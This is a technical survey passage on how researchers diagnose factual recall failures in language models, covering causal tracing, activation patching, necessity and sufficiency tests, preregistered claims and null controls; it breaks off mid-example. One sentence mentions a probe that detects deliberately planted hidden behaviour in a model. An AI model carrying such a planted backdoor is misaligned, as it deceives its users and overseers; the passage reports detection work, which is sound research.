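# Evidential standards for mechanistic explanations of factual recall failures in language models

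## How language models recall facts and how a failure is diagnosed

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns many facts in training and reproduces them in response to prompts. A *factual recall failure* occurs when the model answers a factual question wrongly despite evidence that it has stored the right answer. For example, it may answer correctly when the question is rephrased. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to trace these failures to particular parts of the model. A *diagnosis* is a claim that a specific fault in specific internal parts produces a defined set of errors. Diagnoses are much easier to propose than to establish, because almost any disturbance inside a network changes some of its answers.

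A model can also answer wrongly because it never learned the fact, and a retrieval fault can't explain that kind of error. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) call a fact that the model never encoded an empty shelf, and a stored fact that it fails to reach a lost key. On their benchmark, frontier models encode nearly all the facts but still commonly fail to recall them, so lost keys make up a large part of the factual errors that remain in strong models. Letting a model reason before it answers corrects a substantial fraction of these recall failures.

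### From prompt to answer

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital city, Paris). A prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the object. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) use the example prompt "The capital city of France is".

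The model splits this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running total, the *residual stream*. It passes through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer adds two things to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer only adds to the stream, but the vector it adds can cancel part of what was there.

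Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at "is" computes a weight for every position up to and including its own, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at "is". An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The values between the two multiplications are its neurons. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at "is" to compute a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If "Paris" has the highest logit, the model outputs "Paris".

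Because the stream is a sum, the logit of "Paris" is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step, with a term for each head and each MLP layer. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each head or layer contributed to the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon", and to the difference between them. When the model errs, the useful difference is the *error margin*, the logit of the wrong answer minus that of the right one, which is positive as long as the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

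Word order matters because attention heads can use information only from the current and earlier tokens. In "The capital city of France is", the relation comes before the subject, so the vector at "France" can already reflect it. In "France has its capital in", the relation comes after the subject, so whatever the model retrieves at "France" cannot depend on it.

### Tools for reading and tools for intervening

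A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on: a layer, an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations (the intermediate vectors the network computes). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools in use, some of which only read activations.

The *logit lens* takes a vector from the middle of the network and scores it against the vocabulary as if it had come from the last layer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the subject "Joe Montana" at layer 22 of GPT-J and found "NFL" and "quarterback" among the top tokens. The method assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, which is only roughly true, and least true early in the network.

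A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to recover some property of the input. Barez and colleagues describe one that identifies the prompts on which a model will show a hidden, deliberately planted behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). A probe can succeed using information that the model never uses, so a high score is not evidence that the information causes the model's behaviour.

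A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, in the hope that each feature will represent one recognisable thing. For example, one feature might be active whenever the text is about France. The part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out may carry some of the model's computation.

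The remaining tools change the model's computation. *Ablation* replaces a component's contribution with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt. If a researcher zeroes one head during the France prompt, the fall in the logit of "Paris" measures that head's effect. The head may matter even if the fall is small, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal.

*Activation patching* copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used it on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They replaced the vector at the subject's last token with the vector from the same prompt with a different year. This raised the logit of the answer for the substituted year, lowered the logit of the answer for the original year, and hardly changed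 the logits of the answers for other years.

Patching can be used in two directions to study errors. *Denoising* puts a good activation into a failing run, and *noising* puts a bad activation into a correct run. The two can give very different results. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first located the layer by which the vector for the person holds enough information to yield "German". Overwriting that vector with the vector for someone else, from that layer on, broke the right answer in 99.5% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B. Feeding the good vector to the later layers of a run whose earlier layers had processed someone else restored the right answer in only 55.5% of cases. A researcher who saw only the noising result would have thought that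 this vector carried the whole fact.

*Steering* changes a model's behavior by adding a chosen direction to its activations or by scaling a component up or down. For example, a researcher can take the mean activation on prompts that the model refuses, subtract the mean on prompts that it answers, and add the difference to the activations during a new run to make refusal more likely. If this works, it shows that the direction can influence refusal, but the model may ordinarily refuse through a different mechanism.

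### Causal tracing

*Causal tracing* served as the template for later diagnoses. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model stores facts. It requires three runs on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the prompt normally and saves every activation.
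2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the token vectors themselves. The model loses track of what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved activation, at one layer and one position, and lets the rest of the computation follow from it.

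The total effect of the noise is P(clean) − P(corrupted), where P is the probability of "Seattle". The *indirect effect* of the restored activation is P(restored) − P(corrupted). Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows where restoring a single clean activation increases P the most.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, the best layer recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They also restored the stream while holding the MLPs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers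 then lost its effect, which suggests that the recovery depends on the MLPs above them. From these results they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Causal tracing is denoising applied to a failure that the researcher created, which limits its use for explaining natural errors. The noise corrupts the model's representation of the subject, whereas a model that gets the capital of Australia wrong has usually processed "Australia" correctly. An ordinary mistake therefore need not begin where restoring a clean activation undoes the noise. Geva and colleagues note from earlier work that this also need not be the best place to edit the fact.

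### Enrichment and extraction

Geva and colleagues studied how models retrieve facts rather than where they store them. They used GPT-2 and GPT-J, with about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each, and their account has become the standard outline of recall. First, in *enrichment*, MLP layers add attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the final position, where the model produces its answer. Last, in *extraction*, attention heads use that information to select the requested attribute and move it to the final position.

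Part of the evidence comes from experiments that block attention. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

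"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" measured how much information about a subject builds up at its last token by applying the logit lens there and counting how many of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2, zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention over the same layers cut it by less than 30%. Because the measure counts any token related to the subject, a vector can score well and still lack the attribute the question asks for. This limitation is important when studying wrong answers, though it hardly matters when the model answers every prompt correctly.

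The test for extraction was whether an attention layer's output at the final position, read through the logit lens, ranked the model's eventual answer first. At least one attention layer met this test in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention heads do select among candidates. In nearly a third of the prompts, though, no attention layer met the test.

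Later work has kept the outline but qualified most of its details. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied the extraction stage, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and found that it adds up several weak contributions. Some heads read mostly from the subject and promote its attributes regardless of the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still promotes "basketball". Other heads read mostly from the relation and promote many countries at once, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers promote the whole class of possible answers. Often no single contribution is enough to produce the right answer, which wins because it is the only candidate they all support. Wrong candidates therefore receive support even when the model answers correctly. The relation also seems to be carried as a separable signal. According to *Tracing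 Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers isolated it from the subject at the final token and transplanted it into other prompts.

The relative contributions of MLPs and attention to factual recall vary with the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the usual early MLP effect, but the earliest attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The paper's main examples are small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The Qwen family also shows evidence of MLP enrichment. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) tests whether MLP outputs at the subject favour that subject's attributes over those of other subjects. It finds that they do in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the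 largest peak in Qwen. This is compatible with the causal tracing result, because causal tracing measures what the answer depends on rather than what the MLPs output.

Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer, using 2,000 correctly answered prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The models could stop processing the subject early, on average around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, but no single layer was enough. The smallest set skipped at least one layer in 33% of Llama's cases and 79% of Qwen's, and in about four out of five cases a second, deeper set of layers could do the same work. It is unknown whether the models ever use this second set in normal operation. Its existence still makes ablation results harder to interpret, because when an answer survives the ablation of a layer, the second set may have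 produced it.

For facts that change over time, Niwa and colleagues found that the year in the prompt affects recall by two parallel routes in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The year alters the subject's vector in the early and middle layers, and information about it also reaches the final position directly from the middle layers on. Models use both routes for most questions, in proportions that depend on the relation. Enrichment and extraction are thus still good names for the early and late stages of recall, but neither stage has fixed layers. A researcher who wants to attribute a failure to one of them must first locate that stage in the model and for the kind of fact being studied.

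### Why a failure needs its own explanation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from prompts that the models answered correctly, a restriction that Niwa and colleagues describe as standard practice. This is sensible for studying how recall works, but Yu and colleagues point out that it leaves open whether the findings apply to errors.

To explain a correct answer, a researcher finds the components that produced it and checks that the answer disappears when they are removed. Explaining a failure also requires a comparison with a correct run. Suppose a model completes "The capital city of Australia is" with "Sydney" but gives "Canberra" for another wording. In the failing run, MLP layers still enrich the representation of the subject, and attention heads still extract an attribute from it. Listing the components that raised the logit of "Sydney" explains little, because heads of the kind that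 Chughtai and colleagues describe may raise it just as much when the model answers correctly. The diagnosis has to explain how the two runs differ, so choosing a different comparison run can lead to a different cause.

A failing run may also differ from a correct one because something did not happen. In a toy model with invented numbers, only two heads affect the answer. Head A adds 6 to the logit for "Sydney" and 4 to the logit for "Canberra" in both runs. Head B adds 5 to the logit for "Canberra" in the correct run but only 1 in the failing run.

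| Run | Logit of "Sydney" | Logit of "Canberra" | Error margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Failing run | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Failing run, head A set to zero | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Failing run, head B set to zero | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Failing run, head A patched from the correct run | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Failing run, head B patched from the correct run | 6 | 9 | −3 |

Suppose a model recalls a fact in one run but fails in another because attention head B contributes too little. Ablating head A removes the error, so head A appears to be at fault, even though it behaves identically in both runs. Ablating head B makes the error worse because it removes the little that head B still contributes. Patching head B's output from the correct run into the failing one identifies the fault directly. Real diagnoses can take this form; for example, one of the faults that Yu and colleagues propose is that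 lower MLP layers supply too little information about the subject. However, patching in a large enough part of a correct run will fix the error without showing much about where it came from.

### Four criteria

A diagnosis is credible if it passes four kinds of test. First, the blamed components should be necessary and sufficient for the error, so that restoring their normal state removes it and putting their faulty state into a correct run produces it. Second, the diagnosis should predict held-out errors, meaning errors on questions that weren't used to form it, because a pattern found in past errors may be a coincidence. Third, a repair based on the diagnosis should remove the diagnosed errors on new questions too and leave other answers unchanged, because stopping an error doesn't by itself show what caused it. Fourth, different intervention methods should identify the same components,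 because any single method may be unreliable.

Barez and colleagues observe that the sets of components researchers identify are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. Different methods can also give conflicting results. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, Choe and colleagues recovered much of the right answer's probability by restoring early attention outputs, but corrupting those outputs barely lowered it. They concluded that the corruption had failed to suppress attention properly, and a third method, which set the outputs to zero, supported the restoration result. If they had run only the corruption test, they would have concluded that those attention layers contributed little to recall.

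## Defining the failure and stating the claim

Before running any of these tests, a researcher has to decide which errors the diagnosis should explain. Some of the answers marked wrong on a benchmark are correct, some concern facts the model never stored, and only the rest are recall failures. Analyzing them together can produce a false diagnosis, because a model may process unfamiliar subjects differently from familiar ones. If many of the errors concern facts the model never learned, the components that stand out in the failing runs may do so only because they respond to unfamiliar names.

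### Is the error a recall failure?

Scoring is the easiest thing to check, and it can be badly wrong. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on medical exam questions and then tested them on general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the score of Llama 3.1 8B (a model from 2024) fell from 65% to 44%. The test used exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text agrees with a listed one, so a change in wording can look like a loss of recall. The researchers classified 300 answers that exact match had accepted before fine-tuning and rejected after it. In 77.3% of them the problem was format or length, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300. A mechanistic account of these rejections would mostly have explained why the format or length of the model's answers had changed.

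Whether the model has stored the fact is harder to establish. Calderon and colleagues test this by behaviour alone, which lets them include closed models. Their benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Two of the ten test storage. In one, the model reads the article until just before the answer and has to continue it. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished sentence. A model that has stored the fact should be able to produce it when given a passage like the one in its training data. Four more questions test recall without the passage: two wordings of a question that asks for the object given the subject, and two wordings of the reverse question. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions.

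The model answers every question eight times and another model grades the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions, and *knows* it if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on all four recall questions. Success on one question is enough to count as storage, but a model that can recall a fact should still do so when the question's wording or direction changes. Calderon and colleagues switch off reasoning for the storage questions because a model could otherwise work out a fact it never stored.

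The study tested 13 models. The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not directly know, and at most 20% of those they did not encode. That difference is good evidence that the storage questions measure something real.

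The failures are also more common for rare facts and reversed questions, which matters for choosing a comparison set. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, although reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Rewording the questions made no significant difference. A researcher who compares failing runs on rare subjects with correct runs on famous ones will therefore find components that track fame, whether or not they are involved in the failure.

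Mechanistic work needs open models, where the storage check removes many more errors. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and most published diagnoses concern models well below 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues also classify whole facts, counting a fact as unknown if the model misses any of the four recall questions, whereas a mechanistic diagnosis concerns a particular wrong answer to a particular prompt. They use "recall failure" only for facts that the model still fails to recall when it reasons. A diagnosis of direct answers should also include the facts that the model recalls only with reasoning, and these may be better cases to study because the model can produce the answer.

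A test that is easier to run gives the model the first token of the right answer and lets it continue. When Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 open models from 2024 and 2025 in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, it corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, while a random first token lowered accuracy. But the correct first token also makes the answer easier to guess. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess "Paris" without ever having known it.

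Sok and colleagues separated guessing from recall by pairing questions with the same type of answer and giving the model each question with the first token of either its own answer or its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model gave the right and wrong starts about equal probability, and used only questions where the right start was not among the model's main candidates. If the first token worked only as a hint, the model should have continued both starts with equal confidence. The four models tested continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, so some of these errors are recall failures. But for any single question, a preference of that size is weak evidence of whether the model has stored the answer.

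A reasonable rule is to count an error as a recall failure only if a grader who judges meaning agrees that the answer is wrong, and if the model gives the correct answer in most samples to another prompt that contains no part of that answer. This rule selects the failures that are easiest to undo. It also leaves cases undecided when no tested prompt elicits the fact, because an untested one might. Researchers should report how many errors each condition excluded.

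### What a testable claim has to name

Suppose that a researcher has such a set and proposes that the model gets capitals wrong because an attention head extracts the wrong city. It is hard to think of a result that would contradict this. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up an older complaint by Leavitt and Morcos, that some explanations in the field redescribe behaviour without risking refutation, and argues that claims must be testable if they are to help anyone debug a model. To be testable, a diagnosis has to name seven things:

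- the error set, with the rule by which an error gets into it;
- the comparison set, meaning the correct runs that define normal behaviour;
- the components, including the layer and the token position;
- the fault, meaning how their state differs from normal;
- the output measure, such as the error margin;
- the scope, meaning the models, relations, languages and prompt formats to which the claim applies;
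- a result that would refute it.

Here is the claim about capitals again, with an invented head and invented numbers:

The failure occurs when Llama 3.1 8B completes an English prompt of the form "The capital of X is" with a larger city, although it names the capital in at least five of eight samples under another wording. The test compares each failing prompt with a reworded one that the model answers correctly. The claim is that head B contributes at least 2 logits less to the capital at the final position in the failing run than in the correct run, and that giving head B its output from the correct run makes the error margin negative in at least 60% of cases, on countries not used to choose the head. The claim fails if head B's contribution is normal, if the rate is below 60%, or if the same intervention on a random head from the same layer gives a rate within 20 percentage points of head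 B's.

To write out the claim, researchers have to specify whether the failure comes from a head that promotes Sydney too strongly or one that promotes Canberra too weakly, which the vague version left open.

Researchers must set the numerical thresholds before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that a reader of a claim such as "this head is an induction head" can't tell whether the researcher found a mechanism or fitted a story to noise. If the researcher sets a threshold in advance and the claim misses it, nobody can quietly weaken the claim afterward. The 60% in the example is still arbitrary, but the important thing is that the researcher chose it before seeing the result.

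Even a precise claim leaves choices open. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines a causal query as any well-specified quantity about a network and its inputs, and gives as an example how much an attention head contributes to correct factual recall. Getting a number for that requires a choice of prompts, of what replaces the head's output, and of an output measure, and several options may be equally defensible. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes that researchers list the defensible options beforehand, run every combination, and use published code to convert each result into a claim. They then report

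π* = max n(c) / N

where N is the number of combinations and n(c) is the number that lead to claim c. A claim passes at tolerance α if π* is at least 1 − α. If 34 of 40 analyses blame head B, π* is 0.85, which passes at a tolerance of 0.2 and fails at 0.1. The paper tests the idea on only one model and one task, so it is too early to say what value a good diagnosis should reach. Reporting the number costs little beyond computing time, however, and it exposes a diagnosis that depends on one lucky choice.

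### Grades of claim and the causal ladder

Researchers use the word "responsible" for findings of very different strength. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such findings by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. *Association* concerns what goes together in observed data, such as whether head B's output differs when the model errs. *Intervention* concerns what happens when researchers change part of the model, such as whether altering head B changes the error rate over a set of prompts. A *counterfactual* concerns a single case, such as whether a model that answered "Sydney" to a given prompt would have answered "Canberra" if head B had behaved normally. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

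Diagnoses of recall failures come in four grades, which map onto the ladder roughly as follows.

| Grade | What it says of head B | Evidence it needs | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Its activity separates errors from correct answers | Accuracy on held-out errors, above that of simple cues such as the subject's popularity | Association |
| Control | Changing it changes how often the model errs | An intervention that outperforms equally large changes elsewhere | Intervention |
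| Localisation | The fault lies here, and not in parts that would serve as well | Restoring the head removes the error, its faulty state causes the error in a correct run, and rival components do worse | Intervention; counterfactual for a single error |
| Mechanism | Specific steps lead from the fault to the wrong answer | A test of each step, and correct predictions for new conditions | Counterfactual |

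Most problems arise when evidence of control is treated as evidence of localisation, because a steering vector or patch can change an answer without acting on a part of the model that the answer normally depends on.

Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary activation patching reaches only the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder, intervention, and not the third, counterfactuals. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have answered if layer 5 had been in the state it takes for "The Colosseum is in". They say that answering this requires inferring the hidden factors behind this particular run, making the change, and then computing forward with those factors held constant. Patching makes the change but provides no causal model for the other two steps.

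For raw activations this seems too strict. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a network is a fully known deterministic causal model, so once the input and the intervention are fixed, only one result is possible and there are no hidden factors to infer. A researcher can therefore answer the question about layer 5 by running the model again with that one change. The third rung becomes hard to reach when the claim is about concepts. "If the model had retrieved the right country" does not specify which activations should change or to what, and different ways of translating it into activations may give different answers. A patched run also answers the question for only one prompt.

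Interpretability papers often claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate the rung of each claim's wording and of its method, with some human checking. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the claims the model could score. Typically, researchers had patched activations and then written that a component "encodes" something or that they had found "the circuit". The figure drops to 47% if such phrases are treated as mere convention, and it ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models rated the claims from one fixed prompt. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, since its codebook treats the word as a third-rung claim while its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Overstatement is therefore common, though its exact rate is unknown,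 and authors would do better to state the grade outright than to rely on a verb to convey it.

### Identification assumptions

An intervention result supports a causal claim only if certain conditions, called *identification assumptions*, hold. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) names three for activation patching. The chosen components must account for all the causal paths, the patch must not activate parallel paths that are normally idle, and the output measure must capture the behaviour in question. There is reason to doubt the first two assumptions for factual recall, since Hochman and colleagues found that a second set of layers can often perform the same function as the first set.

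A large patching effect does not show that these conditions hold. Lin and Liu call the error of treating it as if it did "validation metric substitution". Their remedy comes from econometrics, where authors of a causal claim routinely state what it rests on. They ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
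3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how sensitive the result is to it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

To show the need for this, they audited ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions in passing and four stated none. Five offered a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part. The two that did distinguish them were both critiques of method, one about misleading results from patching subspaces. In an extension to 30 papers with two coders, again none had a dedicated section, and 19 or 26 substituted a validation score, depending on how the coders' disagreements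 are settled.

The extension adds less than it appears to. Its coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research strand, and they couldn't tell from an abstract whether the body of a paper has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu nevertheless present the zero out of 30 as their robust finding. The two coders also agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That leaves the audit of ten, in which one coder searched the main text of papers that Lin and Liu had picked by hand. We can't infer from it how widespread the omission is. Lin and Liu concede this and rest their case on the stronger, logical argument that a reader who doesn't know the assumptions can't check whether the conclusion follows.

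They also consider the reply that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and answer that authors who avoid causal language are exempt. This exemption is narrow for recall failures, because saying that a fault in head B produces an error is a causal claim. Only a tool that detects errors without explaining them would qualify.

### Controls specific to the blamed variable

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, turns this general demand into a concrete control. The starting point is that a variable can be present in the activations, attributable to a few components, and open to manipulation, without the model using it. Every positive result therefore needs a comparison that goes through the same procedure with the variable's identity removed:

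specificity = Δ(real intervention) − Δ(matched null intervention)

where Δ is the effect on the output. Only the excess counts as evidence.

Eftekharizadeh's experiments concern self-explanation rather than recall. A model answered a multiple-choice question after reading that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option, and then had to explain its answer. The experiments tested whether the computation behind the explanation used the information about the expert's choice. In Llama 3.2 3B, a set of fitted directions captured that information almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and erasing them changed the output more than erasing random directions with similar statistics. However, directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the result failed the standard, which required them to reproduce clearly less than half. The effect was also tiny, about 0.3%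 of what changing the expert's choice would do, but it would have passed if random directions had been the only control.

The same control is easy to build for a recall diagnosis. If a researcher attributes the failure to a direction that separates failing runs from correct ones, the control is a direction fitted to the same runs after shuffling the "failing" and "correct" labels. If the researcher patches in head B's output from a correct run about Australia, the control is to patch in its output from a correct run about Brazil. If the Brazil patch reduces the error margin just as much, the original patch only disturbed the wrong answer and did not supply the missing fact.

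Researchers also need to check the sizes of the edits. One smaller model passed Eftekharizadeh's test on one measure, but in that case the real intervention had changed the activations roughly three to twelve times as much as the nulls had. A failed test means only that the researcher has not established the claim for that site and method. The model may use the variable by some other route.

### Whether a working fix needs a mechanism

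Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Nanda and others that interpretability researchers should judge their work by its success on well-chosen practical tasks rather than by how well it explains a model's internals. On this view, a detector that catches most recall failures, or a steering vector that prevents them, is useful whatever causes the errors. This is right within limits. A company that runs a detector on a stable stream of questions can measure how often the detector is wrong, and needs only the lowest grade of claim.

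Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other tasks only if we can rule out internal explanations that would do equally well on the test task but fail on the others. They cite model edits that fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. A detector of recall failures could also stop working when conditions change. On facts like those of Calderon and colleagues, where rare subjects account for a disproportionate share of the failures, a detector that had only learned to recognise rare subjects would score well, but it would miss failures on reverse questions about famous people.

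The detector can also be tested on reverse questions, and on any other change that somebody thinks of and can sample beforehand. For the remaining changes, knowing the mechanism is the only basis for a forecast. That basis is unproven, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their framework by using it to predict failures in advance.

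## Testing necessity and sufficiency

The most direct way to test a diagnosis is to intervene on the components it identifies as faulty. Returning a component to its normal state shows whether its fault is *necessary* for the error, and putting its faulty state into a correct run shows whether the fault is *sufficient*. A diagnosis needs both tests because a fault can meet one condition without the other.

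### The two tests as formulas

Let F be a failing run, C a matched correct run, and S the component or set of components blamed for the failure. Let m(F) and m(C) be the error margins of the two runs. Let m(F, S←C) be the margin of the failing run when S takes its activations from the correct run and the model recomputes everything downstream. Similarly, let m(C, S←F) be the margin of the correct run when S takes its activations from the failing run.

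- The fault in S is necessary if m(F) > 0 and m(F, S←C) < 0.
- The fault in S is sufficient if m(C) < 0 and m(C, S←F) > 0.

Because m compares only two answers, the researcher also has to check the model's output. A patch that changes the output from "Sydney" to "Melbourne" can make m negative even though the answer is still wrong. If the failure is a refusal to answer, the first token of the refusal replaces the wrong answer in m.

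The size of each effect is a difference between margins:

Δnec = m(F) − m(F, S←C)

Δsuf = m(C, S←F) − m(C)

Δnec and Δsuf are naturally compared with the total gap between the runs, G = m(F) − m(C). If S carries the entire difference, both equal G.

When researchers want to explain an error, denoising tests whether the fault is necessary for it, and noising tests whether the fault is sufficient. This reverses the standard advice, which Joshi and colleagues follow, to use denoising to test sufficiency and noising to test necessity. That advice concerns components that produce a correct answer.

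### Choosing the runs and the controls

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each failing prompt, find a correct run on the same fact, usually a rewording that the model answers correctly.
2. Patch S from the correct run into the failing run, then from the failing run into the correct run. Record the answer and m each time.
3. Repeat both patches with randomly chosen components of the same kind, number and depth.
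4. Report the share of errors removed, the share of correct answers turned into the original error, and the mean Δnec and Δsuf, all next to the figures for the random components.

The share of errors a patch corrects can differ sharply from what its mean effect suggests. If a patch always lowers m from +6 to +1, its mean effect is large but it corrects no errors. Lowering m from +0.2 to −0.2 corrects every error, but many other patches might do the same.

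Rewording a prompt moves its tokens, so the researcher has to match positions by role, for example the last token of "Australia" in both prompts. The rewording should also keep the relation on the same side of the subject. Otherwise only one of the vectors at "Australia" can reflect the relation, and the two differ for a reason unrelated to the failure.

How alike the two runs are affects whether the two tests agree. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that noising and denoising measure different quantities. In terms of the error margin, the difference between them is

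Δsuf − Δnec = m(C, S←F) + m(F, S←C) − m(C) − m(F)

This *interaction* is how much the effect of S depends on the state of the rest of the network. It is zero if the effects of S and everything else add up. It can be large only if S and the rest of the network both change a lot between the runs and the later layers respond nonlinearly.

They measured it mostly in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. One of their tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), is used in much of the work on circuits. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". On a grammar task whose paired prompts differed by one word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). On IOI with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

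Closely matched runs are preferable, but they can be too similar. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in the IOI prompts, some attention heads that help detect the repeated name dropped out of the top ranks, because both prompts contained a repeated name. The two runs should therefore differ in whether recall succeeds and in as little else as possible.

### Why a cure by ablation does not locate the fault

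In the earlier toy model, ablating one head removed an error that the head had not caused. A simpler version, also with invented numbers, includes a test of sufficiency. Head A adds 3 to the logit of "Sydney" in every run. Another part of the network adds 4 to the logit of "Canberra" in a correct run but only 1 in a failing run.

| Run | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run | 3 | 4 | −1 |
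| Failing run | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Failing run, head A ablated | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Failing run, head A patched from the correct run | 3 | 1 | +2 |
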